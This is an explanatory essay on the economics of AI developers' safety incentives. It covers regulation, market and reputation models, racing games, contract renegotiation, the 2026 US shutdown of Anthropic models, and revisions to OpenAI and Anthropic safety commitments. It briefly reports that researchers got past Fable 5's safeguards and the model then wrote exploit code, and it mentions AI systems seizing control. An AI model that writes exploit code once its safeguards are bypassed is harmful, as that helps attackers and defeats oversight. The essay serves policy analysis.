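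Suppose that, in the plan that starts with a year of learning, half of the compute labelled as safety research does nothing for safety. By Gan's formulas, the productivity needed to keep both promises then rises from 0.69 to 0.91. If none of that compute helps safety, the required productivity is 3.7. The regulator may not notice, because slow progress could equally mean that safety research is hard. Gan recommends paying for better measurements of productivity, but these would help only if the regulator also knew how much real work the developer had done.

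The rules also give developers different reasons to do safety research. A developer can satisfy a compute floor by running the required number of chips, even if it discovers nothing. Under a ceiling, a developer that skimps on safety research must wait longer to build its next model. The ceiling therefore rewards results by letting developers build sooner, which they value highly.

But that reward depends on outside assessors who can estimate the monthly chance of an event that has never happened. They would have to rely largely on tests and on what the developer tells them, and a low estimate benefits a developer that is eager to move on. If hiding flaws is an easier way to lower the estimate than fixing them, the ceiling gives the developer a reason to hide them. A limit on training compute is much easier to enforce, but a developer gains nothing from making its models safer under such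 a limit unless the regulator raises it in response to evidence that the developer cannot easily manipulate.

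## Do customers, reputation and rivals reward safety where no contract does?

AI developers do a good deal of safety work that no regulator or contract demands. A travel agency loses business if its chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelled bookings, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment against many types of accident.

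It offers less hope about catastrophes and cites a growing number of reports that leading developers rush their tests for dangerous capabilities. Unlike everyday errors, which are frequent and hurt the people who pay for the model, a catastrophe would be rare and would mostly hurt outsiders.

### How much of the gain reaches the developer?

Even when customers value safety, the developer may receive only part of what its work is worth to them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models a developer that sells access to one AI model to several competing firms. Both sides can reduce accidents by collecting data for safety training. If the developer collects $n$ data points and a customer adds $k$ of its own, the customer's avoidable accident costs are proportional to

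$$\frac{1}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, reflects that the developer's general data help each customer less than the customer's own data do. A higher $\beta$ means accidents fall faster as data accumulate.

The developer has already paid for training when it bargains over fees, so the fee depends on the model's value to the customer, not on the training cost. If the developer charges a subscription, it gets a share $\phi$ of the customer's gain. As long as customers also do some training themselves, the developer then collects only a fraction $\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$ of the data that would be best for the industry. With $\phi$ and $\rho$ both at one half, that fraction is a quarter. If the developer instead charges by the amount of text, and five customers sell close substitutes, the fraction is about an eighth, because such a charge also reduces the customers'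 sales.

This shortfall does not make the final products less safe. Each customer has a target $K$ for the total and fills whatever gap the developer leaves:

$$k=\max(0,\,K-n^{\rho}).$$

Most of the loss is duplication, since every customer pays for training that the developer could have done once for all of them. Products become less safe only if the developer does so much that customers do none. In that case, if $\beta$ is also one half and the customers hardly compete with each other, the developer collects 57 percent of the best amount, and avoidable accident costs are 15 percent higher than they should be.

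Competition between customers, however, may lead them to do more safety training than would maximise their industry's profit. With five firms selling close substitutes, a cut in one firm's accident costs is worth 3.7 times as much to that firm as to the whole industry, because the firm takes sales from the other four. The extra training can offset some of the developer's neglect.

Tsoy also finds that it doesn't matter how a regulator splits a given liability between the developer and its customers. A developer that pays for more of the accidents raises its fees, and safety investment stays the same. A regulator that subsidises the developer instead could recover part of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit.

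Tsoy's model covers errors that fall steadily as training data grow, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. No customer bargains on behalf of the people a catastrophe would hurt, so the share $\phi$ may be close to zero for safety work aimed at preventing one.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

A regulator might set a minimum safety standard for the firms that deploy AI models, since those firms know best what can go wrong in a hospital or a bank. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a standard can make products less safe if it is weak and places no requirements on the developer.

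In a simple version of their model, the developer spends $s_0^2$ to bring an AI model to safety level $s_0$. A second firm adapts it and spends $(s_1-s_0)^2$ to bring it to level $s_1$. The product earns revenue equal to $s_1$, which the two firms have agreed to split equally.

| Minimum standard | Safety added by the developer | Safety added by the adapting firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
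|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the adapting firm | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the adapting firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the adapting firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the adapting firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the adapting firm adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer provides. If the developer does nothing, the product ends up at 0.25 and earns little. A standard of 0.38 protects the developer from this result, because the adapting firm would have to reach 0.38 alone. Doing nothing now loses the developer 0.06 in revenue but saves it 0.0625 in costs, so it does nothing. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives both firms a share,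 some weak standard reduces safety.

A strict standard for the adapting firm alone raises safety, but the developer then does just enough to keep that firm in business and takes all the profit. Standards for both firms double safety and leave each firm with more profit than it had without any rule.

The firms need a regulator to reach a result they both prefer because the adapting firm would not keep an agreement to reach it. Suppose they agreed that each would add 0.5. Once the developer had done so, the adapting firm would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it kept the agreement, and the developer would be left with 0.125. A developer that expects this will not add its 0.5. The standards prevent the adapting firm from going back on the agreement, so they work as a commitment for both. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly ask for regulation.

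In Tsoy's model, a weak standard for customers has no effect rather than backfiring. Customers already fill any safety gap up to their target $K$, so a standard below $K$ gives the developer no new protection. The developer also bargains over fees after training, and a less safe model earns it less, whereas Laufer and colleagues fix the division of revenue beforehand. Tsoy attributes the different results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

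Which model fits probably depends on the flaw. A bank can collect examples of bad mortgage advice and train an AI model until it rarely gives any, but it can do little about a model that deceives users in ways nobody at the bank knows how to detect. For flaws like that, a standard for the bank is a poor substitute for one that binds the developer.

### What a good name is worth

Customers who cannot judge a model before they buy it have to rely on the developer's reputation. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013), in *Reputation for Quality*, study a firm whose quality depends on its past investment, which customers never see. As in the inspection model of Varas and colleagues, quality changes at random times, on average $\lambda$ times a year. The firm's reputation, $x$, is the probability customers assign to its quality being high, and what they pay depends on it.

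Investment pays if $\lambda\Delta$ is at least its yearly cost, where $\Delta$ is how much more the firm is worth with high quality than with low quality. High quality is worth more only because it leads to different news. If news that settles the matter arrives at a rate of $\mu$ a year, then

$$\Delta=\int_0^\infty e^{-(r+\lambda)t}\,\mu\,G(x_t)\,dt,$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and $G$ is the amount at stake when news arrives. Customers may learn from successes that only a high-quality firm can have. Such a success lifts the firm's value from $V(x)$ to $V(1)$. Or they may learn from failures that only a low-quality firm has, which cut its value from $V(x)$ to $V(0)$. The table assumes, for simplicity, that a developer's value rises in a straight line from 10 billion dollars with no trust to 60 billion with full trust.

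| Customers' belief that quality is high | Gain from a success (billions) | Loss from a failure (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 5 | 45 |

If customers learn from successes, a firm with a poor reputation has the most reason to invest. Its reputation rises as it invests, but once customers trust it, it invests less and its reputation gradually falls again. Over time, all firms go through this same cycle, whatever reputation they started with.

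If customers learn from failures, the incentives reverse. A trusted firm invests in safety to protect its reputation, while a distrusted firm has little left to lose and stops investing. Customers expect this, so they trust the distrusted firm even less. Two identical firms can therefore end up with very different reputations because one had bad luck early on. The level of reputation at which a firm stops investing also depends partly on what customers expect, and many different cut-offs can persist once customers expect them.

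News about AI safety consists largely of failures, since periods without them go unreported. Reputation should therefore motivate developers with a good name but do little to motivate those with a bad one, which are the developers a regulator would worry about most. Test results from an inspector whom customers trust could supply some good news and help a distrusted developer rebuild its reputation.

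In practice, news is seldom conclusive. For some kinds of noisy news, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that if investment is cheap, a firm invests when its reputation is low or middling and shirks when it is very high. Customers who are almost certain that a firm is good blame a failure on bad luck, so the failure does little harm to the firm's reputation. A developer famous for its caution could therefore become careless.

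Reputation gives developers much less incentive to prevent rare disasters than frequent errors. Suppose a developer has 45 billion dollars to lose, a discount rate of 10 percent, and quality that changes once a year on average. If poor training has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a failure that reveals it, reputation makes good training worth about 82 million dollars a year. If such failures come at a rate of 0.2 a year, good training is worth 8.2 billion dollars a year. A reputation can't be worth more than the company, so it has the same ceiling as liability.

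Even 82 million may be too high for catastrophes. The model's customers pay for quality they themselves enjoy, but a customer unharmed by a catastrophe might keep buying from the developer at fault. If a disaster made the public lose faith in all AI, careful developers would suffer too, and a good record would protect them less.

### Rivals in a hurry

Customers can punish a careless developer only if they can switch to a rival, but competition from rivals also pushes developers to hurry. Gan separates this pressure from two others that would exist without competition: impatience for profits, and the fact that others bear part of the danger. If all AI developers merged, they would no longer compete, but the merged company would still be impatient for profits.

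Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they shift resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and catastrophe becomes more likely.

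With enough firms, all of them race even though each expects to lose by it. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, and that there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 150. Each of $N$ equal firms then expects

$$\frac{80}{N}-30.$$

A firm that stays in the race expects a payoff of 10 with two firms, −3 with three and −10 with four. But a firm that leaves while the others carry on expects −30, because it would still suffer from any catastrophe and gives up its chance at the prize. The risk is fixed in this example, but in the paper it rises with the number of firms, which makes matters worse.

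Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer and speeds up its development if there are few enough firms that AGI is worth building, but makes it more dangerous if there are more firms than that. A regulator that limits computing power could therefore do harm in an industry with few firms and good in one with many. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and giving them enough support to pursue both safety and capability. A cautious public AGI project could also help by encouraging private firms to slow down.

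In the same account, a firm can gain by committing to a slower, safer course. If its rivals believe the commitment, they have less reason to hurry and also slow down. The commitment works only if rivals can see that the firm is keeping it, which is hard when it concerns effort inside the company.

Competition can also delay the release of AI models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release an AI system that may turn out to be unsafe. If being first brings a large advantage, firms release too early. Premature release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike, and AI developers use similar methods. But a firm may also wait and let its rivals' customers discover the dangers, and then too few firms enter the market. Choi and colleagues measure both distortions against the timing that would maximise the firms' joint profit.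 Even when that timing would also be best for society, competition can cause firms to release too early.

### The threat of a race

Rivals can also restrain each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and the heads of several competitors voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

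Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability $A$, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research and public preparation advance by themselves at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below this safety level, nothing can go wrong. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives with hazard $\lambda$, which is constant here but can rise with the distance in the full model. Until then, firm $i$ earns

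$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j},$$

so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, by a smaller proportion.

If both firms start at the safety level and move forward with it, each has a value of $P$. If both race, each has a value of $R$:

$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

Both firms do better under joint restraint when $\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. They may still race, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind. Racing against a rival that always races remains worthwhile until $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. Between these two levels, either joint racing or joint restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

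A simple threat supports restraint in this range. Both firms keep to the safety level as long as both have always done so, and if either departs from it, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, and no court is needed to enforce it. Above the higher level, the firms need no threat, since a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

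The threat weakens if cheating takes time to discover. Suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only $L$ years later, when the rival releases its model. A cheat can then build up a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the other firm reacts, and it keeps this lead because neither can exceed full speed. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds.$$

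The first part covers the years before discovery and the second the race that follows. Restraint survives if $B(L)$ is no greater than $P$.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a developer's own profit by 65 percent and lowers its rival's by 26 percent ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.3$). A developer that works safely progresses at half that speed, and the discount rate is 25 percent. Restraint by both developers is then worth 6.7 times a developer's current yearly profit.

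| Yearly hazard above the safety level | Value of a race, in years of current profit | Longest delay in discovery at which restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7.7 | No restraint, even with a very short delay |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 11 months |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 2.4 years |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 or more | At most 3.3 | Any delay |

With a hazard of 0.08, the firms race even though a disaster is likely within about a dozen years, because they would lose only their own profits. If they counted the harm to others, they would slow down at lower hazards. Faster safety research would also help. If it advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the hazard at which restraint becomes possible would fall from 0.10 to 0.04, because the firms would give up less by waiting for it.

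Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside each firm could shorten the delay. This should help most at intermediate levels of danger. When the firms think the danger is low, they race no matter how well they can monitor each other.

Their related paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop but cannot restart. A firm is more willing to stop if its rival will see this quickly and can stop as well. If each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each is not confident enough that the other is rational, even when they can see each other's actions perfectly.

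These models explain restraint in speed better than care in training. In them, safety progress comes from outside the two firms, so neither can secretly do less of it. A rival will notice a much more capable model by the time it is released, but if a developer skips a search for hidden flaws, the rival may learn of it only after a failure years later, or never. A threat to retaliate would therefore deter very little skimping of this kind. Retaliation would also be harder to organise among six firms, some of them in different countries, than between the two in the models.

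### Does outside money add to safety work?

Charities and governments can pay for safety research, but according to a 2026 argument, much of this money may change nothing. A developer does safety work for commercial reasons until doing more is no longer profitable. If a funder supports the same kind of work and publishes the results, the developer can use them and do less itself.

Outside funding for safety can replace a developer's own spending, much as Tsoy's customers train less when the developer trains more. If a developer wants 300 million dollars' worth of a certain kind of safety work and a charity supplies 50 million of it, the developer cuts its own spending to 250 million. The total is still 300 million, and the developer has 50 million more for other things, perhaps including more capable models. The charity would have to supply over 300 million to increase the total.

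This is the extreme case. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the adapting firm adds 0.25 whatever the developer has already done, so outside work would displace nothing. The results differ because of the firms' costs and benefits. Tsoy's customers can buy more safety at a constant price but gain less from each additional unit, so they stop at a target. The adapting firm gains the same from each unit but finds each one harder to add than the last. A developer that has all the safety it can sell will cut back when others do the work, but one that wants more and can't find enough good researchers will probably keep its own staff working on safety and use the outside work as well.

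A second version of the argument is that visible incidents make companies and governments take risks more seriously, so safety work that prevents small incidents may also prevent the effort they would have prompted. This version is much more speculative, because it assumes that small incidents come before large ones and that people respond to them sensibly. The small incidents also do harm. And once AI systems were able to seize control, a failure might no longer serve as a warning.

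Neither version applies to work that developers have little commercial reason to do and that doesn't change how often everyday incidents happen, such as ambitious attempts to align AI far more capable than today's, or research into how countries could verify a treaty. Advocacy for better policy is also exempt, because it changes developers' incentives instead of doing their work for them. It can also matter who does the work, since researchers who care about catastrophes may look for the cause of a problem where a company would be content with a better test score.

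A funder should therefore ask what the developer would have done without the money. For errors that annoy paying customers, the developer would often have done the same work a few months later. For catastrophic risks, the market rewards so little work that funding would displace little. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, research that helps safety keep up with capability also makes it easier for rivals to hold back.

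## Can the two sides be held to their promises once a model is trained?

A principal might promise to reward a developer if five years pass without an incident and to penalize it severely if there is a disaster. But once the developer has trained the model, neither promise can change how much safety work it did, and both sides may prefer to drop the arrangement.

### Why both sides would rewrite the contract

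*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) studies a principal and a risk-averse agent who can renegotiate their contract. The agent signs the contract and then chooses its effort. Before any results are known, the principal may offer new terms, which the agent can accept or refuse.

Suppose the principal is certain that the developer did its safety work. The developer's pay still depends on incidents, which now depend only on chance, and the principal must compensate the developer for that risk. In the one-year example with square-root utility, this costs the principal 2.25 if incidents are frequent and 250 if they are rare. The principal can save this amount by switching to a fixed payment that the developer likes just as much.

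But a developer that expects the fixed payment will skip the work, since it earns the same either way. So no contract can guarantee high effort.

A contract can still get the work done some of the time. If the principal thinks the developer may have shirked, it hesitates to offer fixed pay, because an amount that satisfies a careful developer is more than a careless one would need. If carelessness is likely enough, this overpayment outweighs the savings and the principal leaves the contract alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) derive the highest probability of high effort, $x$, at which the contract survives:

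$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{C'(U_L)\,(q_L-q_H)}{q_H(1-q_H)\,[\,C'(U_0)-C'(U_1)\,]}.$$

$q_H$ and $q_L$ are again the chances of an incident, and $C'(U)$ is the principal's cost of giving the developer one more unit of utility when its pay is already worth $U$. A careful developer gets pay worth $U_0$ without an incident and $U_1$ with one, while a careless developer gets fixed pay worth $U_L$. The more a careful developer's pay varies, the more the principal could save by paying a fixed amount instead, and the lower $x$ has to be.

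With square-root utility, this becomes

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{U_L}{\Delta e}\cdot\frac{(q_L-q_H)^2}{q_H(1-q_H)}.$$

The last fraction is $v_1$, the variance used earlier to measure how much evidence one year of results gives about effort. Weak evidence makes a contract expensive and also makes the principal's promise harder to believe. The table again assumes $\Delta e=1$.

| Yearly chance of an incident (high effort, low effort) | Fixed pay for a careless developer | Highest possible chance of careful work |
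|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 250,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.1%, 0.3% | 250,000 | 67% |
| 0.1%, 0.3% | 1,000,000 | 80% |

Raising everyone's pay helps in this example because richer developers mind the risk less, so the principal gains less by removing it. With logarithmic utility, higher pay would not help.

Developers do not decide about safety at random, but Fudenberg and Tirole show that the same result arises if developers differ slightly in how burdensome they find the work and the principal cannot observe the difference. With rare incidents and the lower pay, two thirds of developers would then do the work and one third would not.

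The problem is most serious when a long time passes between the effort and its results. Fudenberg and Tirole mention military contractors, whose customers need so long to assess new equipment that the two sides have plenty of time to renegotiate the warranty. AI developers are in a similar position because the results of their effort also take a long time to appear.

Wickelgren (2003) notes in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* that later work found the original contract can survive a single round of renegotiation if the agent, rather than the principal, proposes the new terms. The principal can then treat a request for fixed pay as a sign of shirking and refuse it.

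### Does this apply to a large company?

If the developer is risk-neutral, the principal saves nothing by fixing the developer's pay, so the limit on $x$ disappears. A company like Google, whose many shareholders also have other investments, is probably close to risk-neutral. A startup is less so if its founders have most of their wealth in the company.

But a risk-neutral developer may be impatient, which gives both sides another reason to renegotiate. In the earlier example with rare incidents and limited liability, the developer waits about 20 years for a bonus that it values at 26 times the cost of the extra safety work. The principal expects to pay 69 times that cost, so right after training, both would gain if the principal bought out the bonus for 30 times the cost.

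A careless developer values the same bonus at 25 times the cost, so it would also accept the buyout, and the principal would still save money. Doubts about the developer's effort therefore don't protect this contract from a buyout. Impatience can do more damage than risk aversion, because a developer that expects the buyout would never do the work.

### When punishment hurts the public

Regulators mostly threaten developers instead of paying them, but they have a similar problem. Suppose a finished model would bring the public 20 billion dollars in benefits over two years, with an expected harm of 2 billion if the developer trains it carefully and 6 billion if the developer trains it carelessly. Before training, the regulator would like to threaten to block a carelessly trained model. After training, blocking that model would deprive the public of 14 billion in expected net benefits.

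The regulator could instead order repairs. If these take three months and reduce the expected harm by 4 billion, they are worth the 2.5 billion in benefits that the public loses by waiting. If they take six months, the public loses 5 billion, and the regulator would rather allow the model's release. So a regulator is most tempted to accept the flaws that take longest to fix, which often come from training.

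Fines are easier to carry out because they leave the model in use. They work less well when the developer has too few assets to pay, or when paying would bankrupt a company that many people depend on. A regulator can also choose rules that it will still want to enforce later, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, though that limit does not reward safety work.

### Why a developer might hide cheap safety work

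A regulator that cannot commit also has trouble encouraging developers to find cheaper ways to be safe. Suppose it wants the strictest standard that a developer can meet for 100 million dollars a year. If a developer finds a way to meet the current standard for 40 million and the regulator learns this, the regulator will tighten the standard next year until the developer spends 100 million again. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

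The developer would therefore lose 60 million next year by showing how cheap its methods are. At a discount factor of 0.95, the regulator would have to offer it at least 57 million this year to reveal this. But an inefficient developer may be able to pass as efficient for a year for less than 57 million. In that case, it would also take the money, then refuse the tougher standard a year later.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) study this problem for a regulator that learns about a firm's ability from its results and can sign contracts for only one period at a time. They show that no scheme for the first period leads every type of firm to reveal its ability. If the regulator is only slightly unsure about the firm's ability, many types behave alike under the best scheme.

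The regulator could promise to leave the standard alone for several years so that the developer keeps its savings. For AI, this promise would be hard to keep and sometimes unwise, because new models may turn out to be more dangerous than expected. The developer would then struggle to tell whether a tighter standard was a response to new danger or to cheaper safety.

### Who would carry out a costly threat?

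Congress could write a penalty into law, so that no official has to choose it after the fact. A statute also outlasts the government that passed it, and a developer can ask a court to hold officials to the statute's terms. But officials usually still decide whom to investigate, and they can settle for less than the full penalty. A later Congress can also forgive the penalty.

Legal claims by victims avoid much of the problem. A person injured in a disaster gains by suing, even if punishing the developer does nothing for future safety. The developer also cannot renegotiate with its victims just after training, because nobody knows yet who they will be. However, the legislature could cap their claims after a disaster to save an important company, and the developer may not own enough to pay them.

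An independent agency could carry out threats that an ordinary regulator would not. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The same reasoning applies to an agency that gives extra weight to harm. In the example above, an agency that counts each dollar of harm as five would block a careless model, because it would value the harm at $30 billion and the benefits at only $20 billion. It would approve a careful model, whose harm it would value at $10 billion.

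Any weight between about 3.4 and 10 produces these decisions. But the agency would also block a carefully trained model with an expected harm of 6 billion, even though the public would gain from its release. The arrangement works only if the government can't replace the agency's head when a popular model is at stake.

### What the United States did in 2026

In 2026 the US government showed that it can withhold a finished model. On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, the section on this framework cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

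A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

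The government was willing to impose real losses on others. The shutdown also weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But the shutdown was short. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

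In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep these promises, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

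It is much less clear whether the episode gave developers a reason to train models more carefully. A penalty encourages care only if careful developers are less likely to suffer it. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown was weak evidence that Anthropic had been careless. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Other developers may have learned mainly to respond quickly when the government calls.

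Developers also learned that they may feel compelled to comply with a voluntary framework. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received permission for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now need the government's approval in practice, because they face an implicit threat of the treatment Anthropic received.

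The government did not technically break the June order, because it based the shutdown on export-control law. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether that law fits the case. Either way, a developer that relied on the order would have learned within ten days that it offered little protection. The government also treated Anthropic inconsistently. The Atlantic Council notes that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test its models.

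The government reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A secret framework is a poor incentive because developers who have not seen it don't know which safety work will protect them.

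The Atlantic Council wants Congress to pass a law that would bind later administrations too. The Center for American Progress wants any such law to require disclosure and let courts review restrictions. Court review would help careful developers challenge an arbitrary shutdown, but careless developers could also use it to delay a shutdown.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

Developers make promises about safety too, and often nobody can enforce them. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years.

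By May 2024, both leaders of the team had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. It had an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. One of them said that OpenAI had never defined how to calculate the 20 percent, so it could have meant 5 percent a year or almost nothing until the fourth year.

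An outsider would have struggled to prove a breach, because OpenAI could postpone most of the spending until 2027. OpenAI also said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it expected many teams to contribute, which would let it count other teams' work toward the promise.

The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 5 percent of the total after a year and less than 0.1 percent after four. A better promise would name a share of current compute for each quarter and let an outsider check it, though it would still need a definition of safety work.

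### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, but Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026.

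Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions in less than three years. The table is based on the company's public log of updates, the list of changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and Williams and Freund's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| What Anthropic promised | What it did |
|---|---|
| To pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | Dropped the promise in February 2026 |
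| To test its models every three months | Finished one round three days late, then changed the interval to six months in October 2024 |
| To define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Dropped the promise in March 2025 |
| To add stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, once models might help people make chemical or biological weapons | Activated them in May 2025, but excluded some threats from insiders that month |
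| To report on the risk of sabotage by models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | Published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 |
| To start ambitious research projects on security | Started them by April 2026 |
| To show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Changed this in July 2026 to at least 200 employees |

Anthropic kept several of these promises, including the ASL-3 safeguards, which took considerable work. Anthropic (2026) says that the company could put these safeguards in place alone and at a reasonable cost, but that this might not be true of stronger ones. So the company kept its promise while that was affordable and revised it before it had to carry out the most expensive part. It also cited slow government action and the fact that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold as reasons for the revision.

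When a principal and an agent renegotiate, both have to agree to the new terms, but Anthropic can change its policy without asking anyone outside its own governance. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Six months' notice would be a small burden and would give customers and regulators time to respond.

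Anthropic's promise to pause was always weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second also let it do so if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

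They also describe how the old policy could discourage honesty. If Anthropic concluded that a model had passed a threshold, it would have to adopt expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason not to reach that conclusion. Under the new policy, the company can admit that risks are high and still continue.

This is a reasonable defence of the change, but a pledge that a company will drop when it becomes expensive can't reassure anyone about the most dangerous models. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says Anthropic had presented the commitment as unconditional. If Anthropic had stated a condition in 2023, outsiders would have known how much to rely on the commitment.

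The new policy requires Anthropic to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on risk. Anthropic calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Anyone can at least check whether the reports are published. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals.

California's disclosure law binds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish, but they can revise those frameworks. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets such legal requirements with a separate compliance document, so it can set more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without making every goal a legal duty.

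### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes three promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises mainly concern "highly capable" models, meaning AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This promise applies when a delay would hurt the company least, but it could still be valuable because a leading developer is most able to be careful.

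If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures or delay its own model. A single competitor without them would release Anthropic from this promise. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only about 33 percent.

If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This helps good methods spread. A competitor that wanted to raise Anthropic's costs might publicise its safeguards, whereas the ratchet effect would lead it to hide them from a regulator.

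Other leading developers make their safety commitments depend partly on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The same version stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

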